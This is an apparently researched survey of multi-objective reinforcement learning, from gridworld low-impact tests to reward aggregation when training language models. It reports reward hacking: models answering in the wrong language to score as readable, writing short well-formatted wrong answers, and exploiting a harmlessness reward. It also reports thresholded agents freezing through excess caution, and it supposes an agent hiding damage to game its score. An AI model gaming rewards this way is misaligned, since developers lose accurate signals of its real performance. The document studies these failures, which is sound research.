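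Roijers and colleagues developed Expected Utility Policy Gradient in 2018 to maximize the expected utility of returns. The agent plays a full episode, adds up the rewards on each objective, and applies the rule to the totals. It then makes the actions it took more likely in proportion to the resulting utility. Because it never averages the returns before applying the rule, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) correctly scores zero under maximin. Its policy depends on the running totals. In general, methods of this kind are guaranteed only to reach a policy that no small change would improve. Mertens and colleagues used this algorithm for the agent that rotated the employees, and it may have stopped at such a policy.

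Waiting for the end of an episode makes learning slow and noisy. Actor-critic methods speed it up by training a second network, the critic, to predict returns while the first adjusts the policy. Following a proposal by Röpke and colleagues (2025), Mertens and colleagues used a critic that predicts one return per objective, and the agent applies the utility to these predictions. This method is correct for the utility of expected returns. For the expected utility of returns, a critic that predicts only averages would have the same interference problem as stored Q-values, so it would have to predict the utility itself or the whole distribution of returns. Reymond and colleagues (2023) also developed an actor-critic method for nonlinear utilities. *AETDICE* (2026) offers a framework that covers both criteria and learns offline, from existing data.

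Engineers often speed up learning by adding small rewards for progress, such as moving towards a goal. Under certain conditions, these rewards leave the best policy of an ordinary agent unchanged. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew and colleagues warn that this may no longer hold when a nonlinear utility applies to the combined rewards. They suggest treating the extra reward as a separate objective.

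### Planning with running totals

If the agent has a model of its environment, it can plan instead of learning by trial and error. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses tree search, which simulates possible futures from the current position. The agent adds each simulated return to what it has already collected, then applies the utility to the total, so it doesn't need a table of every possible total.

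Computing an exact plan is often infeasible. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* showed that, for expected Nash welfare, even a close approximation is intractable in general. A method with guarantees therefore has to restrict the problem or use more computation. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning with nonlinear preferences*, present a method that provably approximates the highest expected utility of returns.

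A planner can approximate the running totals by rounding each one to the nearest 0.01 at every step. Over 100 steps, the error in each total is at most 0.5, so the maximin score also changes by at most 0.5. A logarithm could change far more if a total is close to zero, and a threshold could change from met to missed. With totals between 0 and 100, the planner must consider about 10,000 values for each objective, or 100 million combinations for two. Each further objective multiplies the number of combinations by 10,000.

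### Adding a concave term to each reward

Lu, Herman and Yu keep the weighted sum but change the rewards. Their algorithm, concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL), adds the same bonus to every objective's reward at each step. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the agent's choice, which is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the agent is certain to take one of them. This bonus is the concave term in the algorithm's name, but it is a function of the action probabilities and does not give any objective diminishing returns.

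The bonus addresses the problem that a weighted sum picks out corners of the front. Suppose an agent chooses between rewards of (10, 0) and (0, 10), with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Without the bonus, it always takes the first. The strength of the bonus, α, determines how far it moves from that corner:

| α | Probability of (10, 0) | Expected rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 1 | almost (10, 0) |
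| 1 | 0.88 | (8.8, 1.2) |
| 5 | 0.60 | (6.0, 4.0) |

Lu, Herman and Yu prove that, with the bonus, each set of positive weights gives exactly one combination of expected returns, which varies smoothly with the weights. Varying the weights reaches every efficient compromise in the modified problem. These compromises differ from those in the original problem, and the difference grows with α.

They tested the algorithm on four simulated robots, with preferences that varied between episodes. It scored higher than the two earlier linear methods on all four, and its results varied much less from run to run than those of a linear method they had adapted to continuous movements. On one robot, they also varied the strength of the bonus. A larger bonus made learning faster and steadier, but at 0.8 the final performance fell. They kept the weights fairly close to equal, so the tests don't cover lopsided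 preferences.

The bonus protects only weakly against domination. If the first action yielded (100, 0) instead of (10, 0), an agent with α at 5 would choose the other action only about once in 70,000 times. The bonus also doesn't depend on what the agent has already collected, so an agent that has served A all week by chance is no more likely to serve B on Saturday.

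## Tests in small simulated worlds

Researchers have compared several of these rules in gridworlds, where an agent moves from tile to tile on a board. The board is small enough that they can work out the best behaviour by hand and see what a trained agent got wrong.

### Worlds with a hidden score

In *Potential-based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Approaches to Low-impact Agents for AI Safety* (2021), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues designed four gridworlds in which an agent should do a task without causing needless damage. The agent receives a primary score for the task and an alignment score for side effects. The researchers grade it on a third score, which it never sees, equal to the primary score minus a large penalty for any damage left at the end.

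Smith and colleagues later tested SFELLA and other soft maximin rules in the same worlds, using code that Vamplew gave them. In their version of Breakable Bottles, the agent carries two bottles along a row of five tiles. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 25 for each bottle delivered. If it carries both bottles at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile along the way. A dropped bottle breaks, which takes 50 points off the hidden score. Carrying one bottle at a time takes 14 steps and scores 36. Carrying both takes 6 steps and scores 44 if nothing falls, but the 27% risk of a breakage lowers the average hidden score to about 28. In Unbreakable Bottles, the agent can pick up a bottle it has dropped, so carrying both is the best plan.

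In Doors, the agent can reach its goal in six moves by leaving two doors open, or in eight by closing them behind it. Each open door carries a hidden penalty of 10 points, so the quick route scores 25 and the careful one 43. In Sokoban, a box blocks the way. Pushing it down is quick but traps it in a corner, where it touches two walls and incurs a hidden penalty of 25 points for each. Pushing it left takes longer, but the agent can undo the move. The quick route scores −4 and the careful one 40.

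The alignment score is "potential-based", meaning that it depends on changes in the amount of damage. The agent loses a point when it causes damage and regains the point if it repairs the damage. If the agent drops a bottle and then picks it up, it has no net loss.

### Paralysis during learning

Vamplew and colleagues (2021) studied two kinds of thresholded lexicographic agents, one with a threshold only on the alignment score and one with thresholds on both scores. According to Smith and colleagues, the 2021 study found that such agents could balance the two objectives but sometimes stopped doing anything useful during learning because every useful action looked too risky.

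In Breakable Bottles, for example, an agent takes many random actions early in training and may pick up a second bottle. It can't put the bottle down again, so every route to the destination now carries a risk of breaking a bottle. If that risk is above what the threshold allows, the agent prefers any action that keeps it where it is, such as trying to pick up a third bottle. Each wasted step loses the agent a point on the primary objective, but that objective only breaks ties between equally safe actions.

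In some of Smith and colleagues' runs, the TLO agent's primary score stopped improving at around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up with SFELLA's until around episode 4,000. The agent recovered because it explored less as training went on and so rarely picked up two bottles. It had not learned what to do with two bottles, so it would presumably still freeze if it ended up with them after training.

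SFELLA gives the agent a reason to keep going. A 27% chance of losing one alignment point reduces the agent's utility by about 0.3. When the primary score is in the low forties, wasting about a dozen steps reduces utility by the same amount, so waiting forever is worse than taking the risk.

Smith and colleagues suggest that a paralysed agent could ask a person for help when the nonlinear rule blocks an action the agent would have chosen using a plain sum and the agent has no other usable plan. If doing nothing is best under both rules, the agent need not ask. Smith and colleagues did not test this proposal, and it depends on someone being available to answer.

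### Scores during and after learning

Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, then ran it for another 100 without exploration. They repeated this procedure 100 times. The TLO agent in this comparison had a threshold on alignment only, and the linear agent weighted both scores equally. The table shows the average hidden score during the 5,000 training episodes.

| World | SFELLA | TLO | Linear | ELA | SEBA |
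|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 4.08 | 1.43 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | −9.33 | −0.48 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 16.35 | 28.71 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 5.28 | −14.98 |

SFELLA scored higher than TLO in three of the four worlds. All three differences are statistically significant, but only the one in Breakable Bottles is large. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022), an earlier version of the work, claimed faster learning only for that world. Faster learning matters most for agents that have to learn in the real world, where mistakes during training do damage.

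After training, SFELLA and TLO both reached the best possible scores in Breakable Bottles (36) and Doors (43), while the linear agent averaged 27.42 and 25. In Unbreakable Bottles, all three scored between 43.6 and 43.7. In Sokoban, TLO scored 40, SFELLA 4.36 and the linear agent −4. According to the paper's abstract, SFELLA performed as optimally as TLO after learning. That is true of the three worlds where SFELLA learned faster, but not of Sokoban.

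If every trained agent in Sokoban took either the quick route or the careful one, an average of 4.36 means that about 19 of the 100 SFELLA agents took the careful one. The quick route, which traps the box, earns 46 primary points with an alignment loss of 1, for a utility of about 2.1. The careful route earns 40 primary points, for a utility of about 3.7 if it involves no alignment loss, as TLO's success suggests. Most SFELLA agents therefore seem to have failed to learn the route that scores higher under their own formula. Smith and colleagues speculate that in Sokoban it is especially important to get alignment right before pursuing the primary objective.

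Unstable estimates may have contributed to the failures in Sokoban. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) describes tests of multi-objective Q-learning in Space Traders, a small world where actions can fail at random. In one version, 10 of 20 runs ended with the best policy when the learning rate stayed constant, and all 20 did when it fell during training, which made late estimates fluctuate less. Smith and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 in the low-impact worlds and don't mention reducing it. Nobody has shown that unstable estimates caused the Sokoban failures, but it would be easy to check.

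The other two soft maximin rules in the table did poorly for different reasons. SEBA squares the alignment loss, and the square of 1 is 1, so it treats a one-point loss as a plain sum does, and its scores are almost identical to the linear agent's. Another reason, according to Smith and colleagues, is that SEBA requires alignment scores of zero or below, whereas these worlds give a positive reward for repairing damage. ELA's utility levels off so early that raising a primary score from 39 to 40 adds almost nothing, so its agents probably had little reason to finish quickly.

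### Changing the scale of the scores

Smith and colleagues expected SFELLA's advantage to be greatest when they changed the scale of the scores, because TLO's threshold suits only one scale. They multiplied the alignment score by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100, then did the same with the primary score. They did not rescale the hidden score. The next table gives the scores after training for each alignment multiplier.

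| World and rule | ×0.01 | ×0.1 | Original | ×10 | ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles, SFELLA | 7.01 | 16.02 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Breakable Bottles, TLO | 17.32 | 27.58 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Breakable Bottles, linear | 26.38 | 27.51 | 27.42 | 35.75 | 36 |
| Doors, SFELLA | 25 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Doors, TLO | 25 | 25 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Doors, linear | 25 | 25 | 25 | 43 | 43 |
| Sokoban, SFELLA | −4 | −4 | 4.36 | 40 | 40 |
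| Sokoban, TLO | −4 | −4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sokoban, linear | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 40 |

No rule worked at every scale. When the alignment score was a hundredth of its original size, all three agents took the quick route in Doors and Sokoban. For TLO, the damage had become too small to push the score below the threshold.

The Doors results match what the SFELLA formula predicts. Leaving the doors open raises the primary score from 43 to 45, which adds 0.044 to the utility. The alignment loss subtracts 1.72 at the original scale, 0.105 at a tenth of that scale and 0.010 at a hundredth. The agent should therefore close the doors in the first two cases and leave them open in the third. A linear agent leaves the doors open even at the original scale, because the gain of 2 exceeds the loss of 1.

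Rescaling the primary scores had no effect on TLO's choices, since multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change which is highest. TLO reached its usual final score in every world at all four scales. SFELLA's logarithm made it nearly as insensitive to scale in Breakable Bottles and Doors, even when primary scores were 100 times as large. But in Sokoban, SFELLA scored 40 when primary scores were a hundredth of their original size and only 3.04 when they were 10 or 100 times as large.

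Scores during learning were also mixed. When the alignment score was rescaled, SFELLA did significantly better than TLO in 6 of 16 tests and worse in 2. Those counts come from the paper's table; its text gives 5 and 2. When the primary score was rescaled, SFELLA did better in 10 of 16 tests and worse in 5. Smith and colleagues accept that this went against their hypothesis. They suggest that a threshold may limit the damage from outsized rewards. SFELLA may be more useful where an agent should respond to unusually high stakes.

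The choice of route doesn't easily explain some of the low scores in Breakable Bottles. An agent that carries both bottles should average about 28, but TLO averaged 17 at the smallest alignment scale and SFELLA averaged 7, roughly 10 and 20 points below the linear agent's usual level. If one trained agent in 100 wandered for 1,000 steps, the average would fall by 10, so a few agents may have been getting stuck even after training. Smith and colleagues don't discuss this.

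Too much weight on alignment caused a different problem in Unbreakable Bottles. When alignment scores were multiplied by 100, SFELLA's final score fell to 39.4 and TLO's to 37.8, close to the 36 that an agent earns by carrying one bottle at a time. Both agents were apparently avoiding accidents they could easily have fixed. The linear agent still scored 43.6.

The linear agent's results in the last column weaken the case against weighted sums. With alignment weighted 100 times as heavily, it matched the best final score in three worlds and came within 0.1 of it in the fourth. Its average score during training was at least as high as TLO's at the original scale in all four worlds. A fixed weight works here because the primary score can't exceed 50, so no gain on the task is large enough to outweigh the damage. Choosing that weight requires hindsight, and SFELLA did well in three worlds without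 tuning. But TLO's threshold had also been tuned to the original scores.

### The effect of rounding

To find out why SFELLA learned faster in Breakable Bottles, Smith and colleagues rounded its Q-values for one objective to the nearest multiple of a chosen number before applying the formula. This made its utility change in steps, somewhat like a threshold. Without rounding, SFELLA averaged 6.54 during learning. Rounding alignment to whole numbers lowered the average to 4.08, and rounding it to the nearest hundred lowered the average to 1.39, about the linear agent's score. Rounding the primary objective to whole numbers made little difference, but rounding it to the nearest hundred lowered the average to −40.38.

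Smith and colleagues conclude that SFELLA does well because it responds to small changes in both objectives across the whole range. The results for moderate rounding support this. The extreme cases are weaker evidence, because rounding a score between −50 and 50 to the nearest hundred usually gives zero, which effectively removes that objective. The agent then can't tell a delivery from a wasted step, so it has no reason to deliver anything.

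A coarse scale isn't always harmful. In Unbreakable Bottles, rounding alignment to whole numbers raised SFELLA's average slightly, from 27.99 to 28.77. Smith and colleagues changed the size of the steps but not their position. They expect that adjusting the position, as a designer does when choosing a threshold, might restore some of the lost performance.

### Food and drink

The low-impact worlds have a task and a side effect. Rolf instead tested MORE on two competing needs and found that the agent learned to satisfy both. Smith and colleagues repeated this study as closely as they could, with 100 runs of 20,000 steps.

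The world has three tiles in a row, with food at one end, drink at the other and a gap in between. Each step has the following effects:

| Tile | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +0.1 | −0.09 |
| Drink | −0.018 | +0.02 |
| Gap | −0.001 | −0.001 |

A linear agent with equal weights gains 0.01 per step on the food tile and 0.002 on the drink tile, so its best plan is to stay on the food tile. Over 5,000 steps, that yields 500 units of food and a drink deficit of 450. In the experiment, the linear agent settled on a single resource, while the MORE and SFELLA agents moved between the two.

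An agent can keep both totals from falling only if it spends about 15% to 18% of its time on the two resource tiles collecting food. MORE and SFELLA both spent about 16% of that time on food. SFELLA collected slightly more food than MORE over the last 5,000 steps (0.98 units compared with 0.55), but the researchers consider the difference unimportant.

To make this balance possible, Smith and colleagues added running totals of past food and drink to the agent's state. Older rewards fade from these totals by 1% per step, so the totals mainly reflect the last few hundred steps. The totals didn't improve results in the four low-impact worlds, so the researchers left them out there.

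### Adding gold

Smith and colleagues then added a gold tile. The agent loses 0.018 units of food and 0.09 of drink for each step it stands on the tile, but it never loses gold it has collected. They expected SFELLA to collect more gold than MORE, because SFELLA's utility for gains keeps rising while MORE's levels off.

This didn't happen when the tile gave only 0.1 units of gold per step, and both agents spent less than 0.1% of their time there. The difference appeared once the tile gave 0.2 or more. At 1.6 units, the highest value tested, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold tile and MORE spent 40, which amounts to about 413 units of gold for SFELLA and 64 for MORE. (The paper gives 413 as the difference, but the step counts imply that it is SFELLA's total.) These tests used only ten runs at each value.

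MORE's visits to the gold tile peaked when the tile gave between 0.2 and 0.4 units per step, then fell as the tile gave more. At those higher amounts, a few visits brought the agent close to the limit of its utility, and further visits only left it with less food and drink. SFELLA's visits levelled off between 0.8 and 1.6 units. Smith and colleagues think these visits might also decline at higher values, but did not test this.

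Gold did not dominate either agent's behavior. SFELLA spent only about 5% of its time on the gold tile. On average, it lost about 2 units each of food and drink per 1,000 steps while gaining more than 80 units of gold. Smith and colleagues regard the loss of food and drink as small.

Whether that loss is small depends on what food and drink represent. Without gold, the SFELLA agent gained a little of both. With plentiful gold, it ran a steady deficit, which would eventually kill an animal however much gold it had. The agent's running total doesn't show the full deficit because past losses fade from it. If the agent loses 0.002 units of food per step and past losses fade by 1% per step, the total settles at about −0.2, even after a million steps in which the agent has lost 2,000 units. Judging by its step counts, MORE's combined total of food and drink rose slightly.

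### Repeating and extending the tests

All these comparisons of SFELLA with other rules come from one research team. An independent replication would be especially useful for Sokoban and shouldn't be difficult, because Smith and colleagues published their code. The Farama Foundation also offers both Bottles worlds in a public collection of test environments (*Breakable Bottles*).

Anyone using that collection should check how it divides the rewards, because with SFELLA a different division could produce a very different agent. The Farama version returns three numbers at each step, whereas Smith and colleagues used two. Judging by their ranges, the three numbers are time, deliveries and dropped bottles. A weighted sum is the same whether time and deliveries are separate or combined, but SFELLA's total is not. If an agent has earned 50 points for deliveries and lost 14 for time, the combined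 score of 36 has a utility of about 3.6. As separate scores, the loss of 14 alone has a utility of about −1.2 million.

Pihlakas and Pyykkö's *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024) extends gridworld testing to needs that an agent can oversatisfy as well as neglect, and to resources that several agents share. In Rolf's world, by contrast, an agent can never have too much food or drink.

### Limits of small worlds

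Breakable Bottles has at most 240 states, counting every combination of the agent's position, the bottles it holds, the bottles it has delivered and the tiles where bottles have fallen. The agent can visit each state many times and store what it learns about each one separately in a table. A neural network has to generalise from states it has seen to states it hasn't, so an error about one state can affect the agent's choices in others. Results from a small table don't show which aggregation rule works best when such errors occur.

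The tests also had only two or three objectives. Smith and colleagues wanted, among other things, a rule that could eventually handle many objectives, and they describe three as a start. The Bottles worlds show that a thresholded agent can freeze with only two objectives, but they don't show how often SFELLA would freeze with thirty.

Smith and colleagues also hoped that balancing several objectives would protect against Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but they left this for future work. The alignment scores in these worlds measure the same damage that the hidden score penalises, so an agent that learns to protect its alignment score also does what its designers want. A test of Goodhart's law would need an alignment score that the agent could raise without preventing the damage, for example by hiding a broken bottle.

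## Combining several rewards when training language models

Developers can train a language model much as they train a gridworld agent. The model is the policy, each answer it writes is an episode, and the reward is a score for the finished answer. Some rewards are simple checks, such as whether the final number in a maths problem is correct or the answer is under a length limit. Others come from reward models, which are neural networks trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Training a language model on these predictions is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting from the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities for the same answers become more different.

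Developers who train a language model on several rewards usually add them up in a weighted sum, which *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the dominant practical workaround and *SPARD* (2026) describes as typical. A survey, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), covers methods that some developers have disclosed. The developers of Kimi k1.5 added a length reward to the original reward, with an explicit weight. Those of QwQ combined automatic checks of maths and code with reward models over several stages of training, and those of GLM-4.5V built a unified reward system that covers many kinds of task. The survey describes such methods as calibrated weighted sums that all face the problem of keeping any one component from dominating.

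The weighting can also be implicit in the mix of training examples. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Anthropic's researchers trained a single reward model on examples of both helpfulness and harmlessness. The language model then exploited the harmlessness part of the reward, so the researchers changed the proportion of helpfulness examples.

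### The reward with the largest spread

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. For each answer, the algorithm adds up the rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

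With two rewards, R₁ and R₂, the advantage is

A = [(R₁ − mean₁) + (R₂ − mean₂)] / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the totals. The same σ divides both deviations, so the reward that varies more within the group contributes more to the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that in a very large group with uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is σᵢ/σ, where σᵢ is that reward's own standard deviation. If the two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has one of about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The second reward then determines nearly all of what the model learns. A designer's weight matters only through its product with the spread, so a weight of 5 on the first reward would make the two equal.

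Suppose a model writes four translations. A checker marks each translation as accurate (1) or not (0), and a formula rates its readability from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Accuracy | Readability | Total | GRPO advantage | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.39 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.28 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.39 | 0.34 |

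GRPO discourages both accurate translations and most strongly encourages answer 4, which is inaccurate but easy to read. If readability ran from 0 to 1, the totals would be 1.2, 1.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and GRPO would encourage the accurate translations. Any weighted sum has this problem with units. Leaving out the division by σ, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, wouldn't solve it, because the two deviations would keep the same proportions.

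Rewards can differ in spread even when each one is a pass or a fail. If a share p of answers passes a check, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half the answers pass and 0.22 when 5% do. An objective that the model rarely achieves therefore starts out with less influence than one it achieves half the time.

### Normalising each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO, which subtracts the average from each reward and divides by that reward's standard deviation before adding the rewards together. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage (0.71 for two rewards), whatever its original scale. In the table, answer 2 now has the highest advantage.

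The researchers tested the method on translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of the readability gain came from answering in English, which the readability formula scored as easy Japanese. The language model GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated the trained model's translations above the original model's 36% of the time. With MO-GRPO, readability rose to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66, and the judge rated the trained model's translations higher 69% of the time.

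In translation into Chinese, much of the damage came from a faulty reward. About 69% of the GRPO model's answers were not in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO and 15% for the original model. When the researchers added a large penalty for answers in the wrong language, these shares fell to about 1% for both methods. With the worst loophole closed, normalising the rewards separately made only a small difference. The judge preferred GRPO's translations to the original model's 72% of the time, and MO-GRPO's 74% of the time.

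A third test combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the first reward but lowered the second, while MO-GRPO barely changed either. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right behaviour when two important rewards conflict, but it also means the model learned very little. They acknowledge that equal influence may be wrong for priorities as different as safety and style.

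Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalise rewards separately, then normalise the sums across the whole training batch so that extra rewards don't make the updates larger. Their main concern is that GRPO discards information. Suppose a model writes two answers, each scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both checks and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second answer passes both. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in that case, so the better answer has a stronger effect on training.

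One test used competition maths problems, with rewards for a correct answer and for staying under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |

GDPO shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy, while GRPO's accuracy fell by nearly 7 percentage points. With larger models the differences were smaller, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few benchmarks. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), by other researchers, uses GDPO to train a model that searches for information.

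### Easy rewards and hard ones

A model can still learn the easy objective first when rewards are normalised separately. In the maths experiment, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length for a model with 7 billion parameters, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

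They had more success with a rule that counts an easy reward only once the answer has met a harder one. Here, an answer earns the length reward only if it is also correct:

| Answer | Plain sum | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

With this rule, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 86%. The effects of changing the length weight also became more predictable.

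The conditional rule is nonlinear and works like a strict priority for a single answer, but the model can still raise its average reward by giving up some accuracy. If its long answers are correct 90% of the time, they earn 0.9 on average. Short answers earn at least 1 under the plain sum, even if they are all wrong. Under the conditional rule, they earn twice their accuracy, so they earn more than the long answers whenever they are correct more than 45% of the time.

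Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, observed an easy objective dominating training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model using GRPO, with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.09, because the model had learned to write short, neatly formatted answers that were wrong.

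Here the weighted sum is highest for an answer that satisfies all three objectives, unlike in a corner solution, but the model stops finding such answers. GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group of answers. If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer. In those groups, accuracy has no effect on training, and no normalisation can change that.

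Yuan and colleagues therefore adjust the weights during training. A reward's weight grows if its average is below that of the other rewards, if its scores vary a lot, or if it has stopped improving. Giving more weight to rewards with low averages resembles applying a concave utility to average scores. The next table shows average accuracy across three maths benchmarks, on which the model scored 55.9% before training.

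| Training method | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 60.7% |
| GDPO | 52.5% | 57.2% |

GDPO's separate normalisation prevented most of the loss in accuracy, but with equal weights accuracy still ended up lower than before training. Using GRPO with a fixed weighting that gave accuracy twice the weight of each other reward helped less than separate normalisation, with accuracy reaching 45.9%.

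Under GRPO, format compliance was 94% with equal weights and 70% with adaptive weights, and length scores fell by a similar amount. The unweighted average of all three criteria fell from 75 to 67. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long answers, which may hit the length limit before the model has closed the required tags. Most users would probably still prefer the model trained with adaptive weights because it is more accurate, but that is a judgement about which criteria matter most.

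### Equal scales without diminishing returns

Within a group of answers, normalising each reward separately still gives a weighted sum, with a weight of 1/σᵢ on each reward. A gain of one standard deviation in readability offsets a loss of one standard deviation in accuracy, however poor the accuracy already is. This is why answer 4 in the translation example has a positive advantage even though it is inaccurate.

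The weights change from group to group, but they depend on how much a reward varies, not on how well the model is doing. A safety score that varies between 0.1 and 0.2 has the same influence as one that varies between 0.8 and 0.9. Under a logarithm, the same 0.1 improvement would count about six times as much in the first case. An objective the model has almost mastered can also keep its full influence as long as a few answers still differ. If 15 of 16 answers have the right format, the remaining one gets a normalised format score of −3.9.

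Ichihara and colleagues prove that MO-GRPO's ranking of answers doesn't change if a designer rescales a reward or adds a constant to it. This invariance is useful when nobody knows what a reward model's units mean, but it removes the zero point that a rule with diminishing returns needs.

### Log-sigmoid rewards

Wang and colleagues' method, from 2024, supplies a zero point by comparing each answer with a reference answer. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that people prefer the first. Applying the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), turns that difference into a probability. (This σ is a function, not a standard deviation.) The transformed reward is

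u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

where r is the answer's reward and r_ref is the reward of the reference answer. In other words, u is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference. Well below the reference, each extra unit of reward adds almost a full unit of u. Above it, the curve soon flattens out, so the model has little to gain by pushing a high reward higher.

Wang and colleagues combine several objectives by adding their transformed rewards. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so if people judge each objective independently for a given answer, the total is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference on every objective. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 99% and 45%. The raw rewards total about 4.4 for both answers, but the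 products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced answer gets the higher transformed total.

Unlike a weighted sum of raw rewards, the transformation also limits how much a gain on one objective can offset a loss on another. If an answer has a 50% chance on each objective, the product is 0.25. If its chance on harmlessness falls below 25%, no improvement in helpfulness can bring the product back to 0.25, because a probability can't exceed 1.

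In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's examples of helpful and harmless answers. They used a larger reward model, which played no part in training, to measure how often an answer beat the original model's median on both objectives. The transformed rewards did better than the best of nine weighted sums at every distance from the original model. The advantage was clear even when the model had changed too little to have much opportunity to exploit flaws in the rewards, which suggests that balancing the objectives produced the advantage. The gap was much larger when the model had changed a lot. The transformed rewards also kept the scores on the two objectives closer together.

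This is a fairly strong comparison because the researchers tuned the weights of the linear rule. However, the larger reward model learned from the same human choices as the reward models used in training, so it may share some of their errors.

The reference has to suit the prompt. In a test with helpfulness alone, a reference of zero for every prompt gave worse results than raw rewards. A Bradley–Terry reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning. For harmlessness alone, the researchers used a polite refusal as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used a reward higher than about 85% of the original model's answers received. When training on both objectives, the references also act as weights. Lowering the reference for one objective makes its curve flatten sooner and shifts training towards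 the other.

### Thresholds as constraints

Other researchers have used thresholds enforced by multipliers, as in constrained decision processes. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop raising each reward once further increases would make answers worse. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. As training raised either reward, a separate evaluation score first rose and then fell.

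Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point a proxy point. They found that the best pair of stopping points differed from the pair found by training on each reward alone, apparently because the rewards were correlated. One version of their method keeps the model as close as possible to the original while bringing each reward up to its threshold. Once a reward reaches its threshold, its multiplier can drop to zero, but training on the other reward may still push that reward past its threshold. Another version prevents this by holding each reward exactly at its threshold.

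A reward that has reached its threshold can't make up for a shortfall in another. The researchers report that the constraints improved the evaluation score, but finding the thresholds requires access to that score during training. In this experiment the score was an average of automatic measures of text quality, not human ratings, and each check with real users would cost money.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) constrains only harmfulness. Annotators ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model whose output is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. The language model maximises helpfulness, while a multiplier keeps its average cost below a limit.

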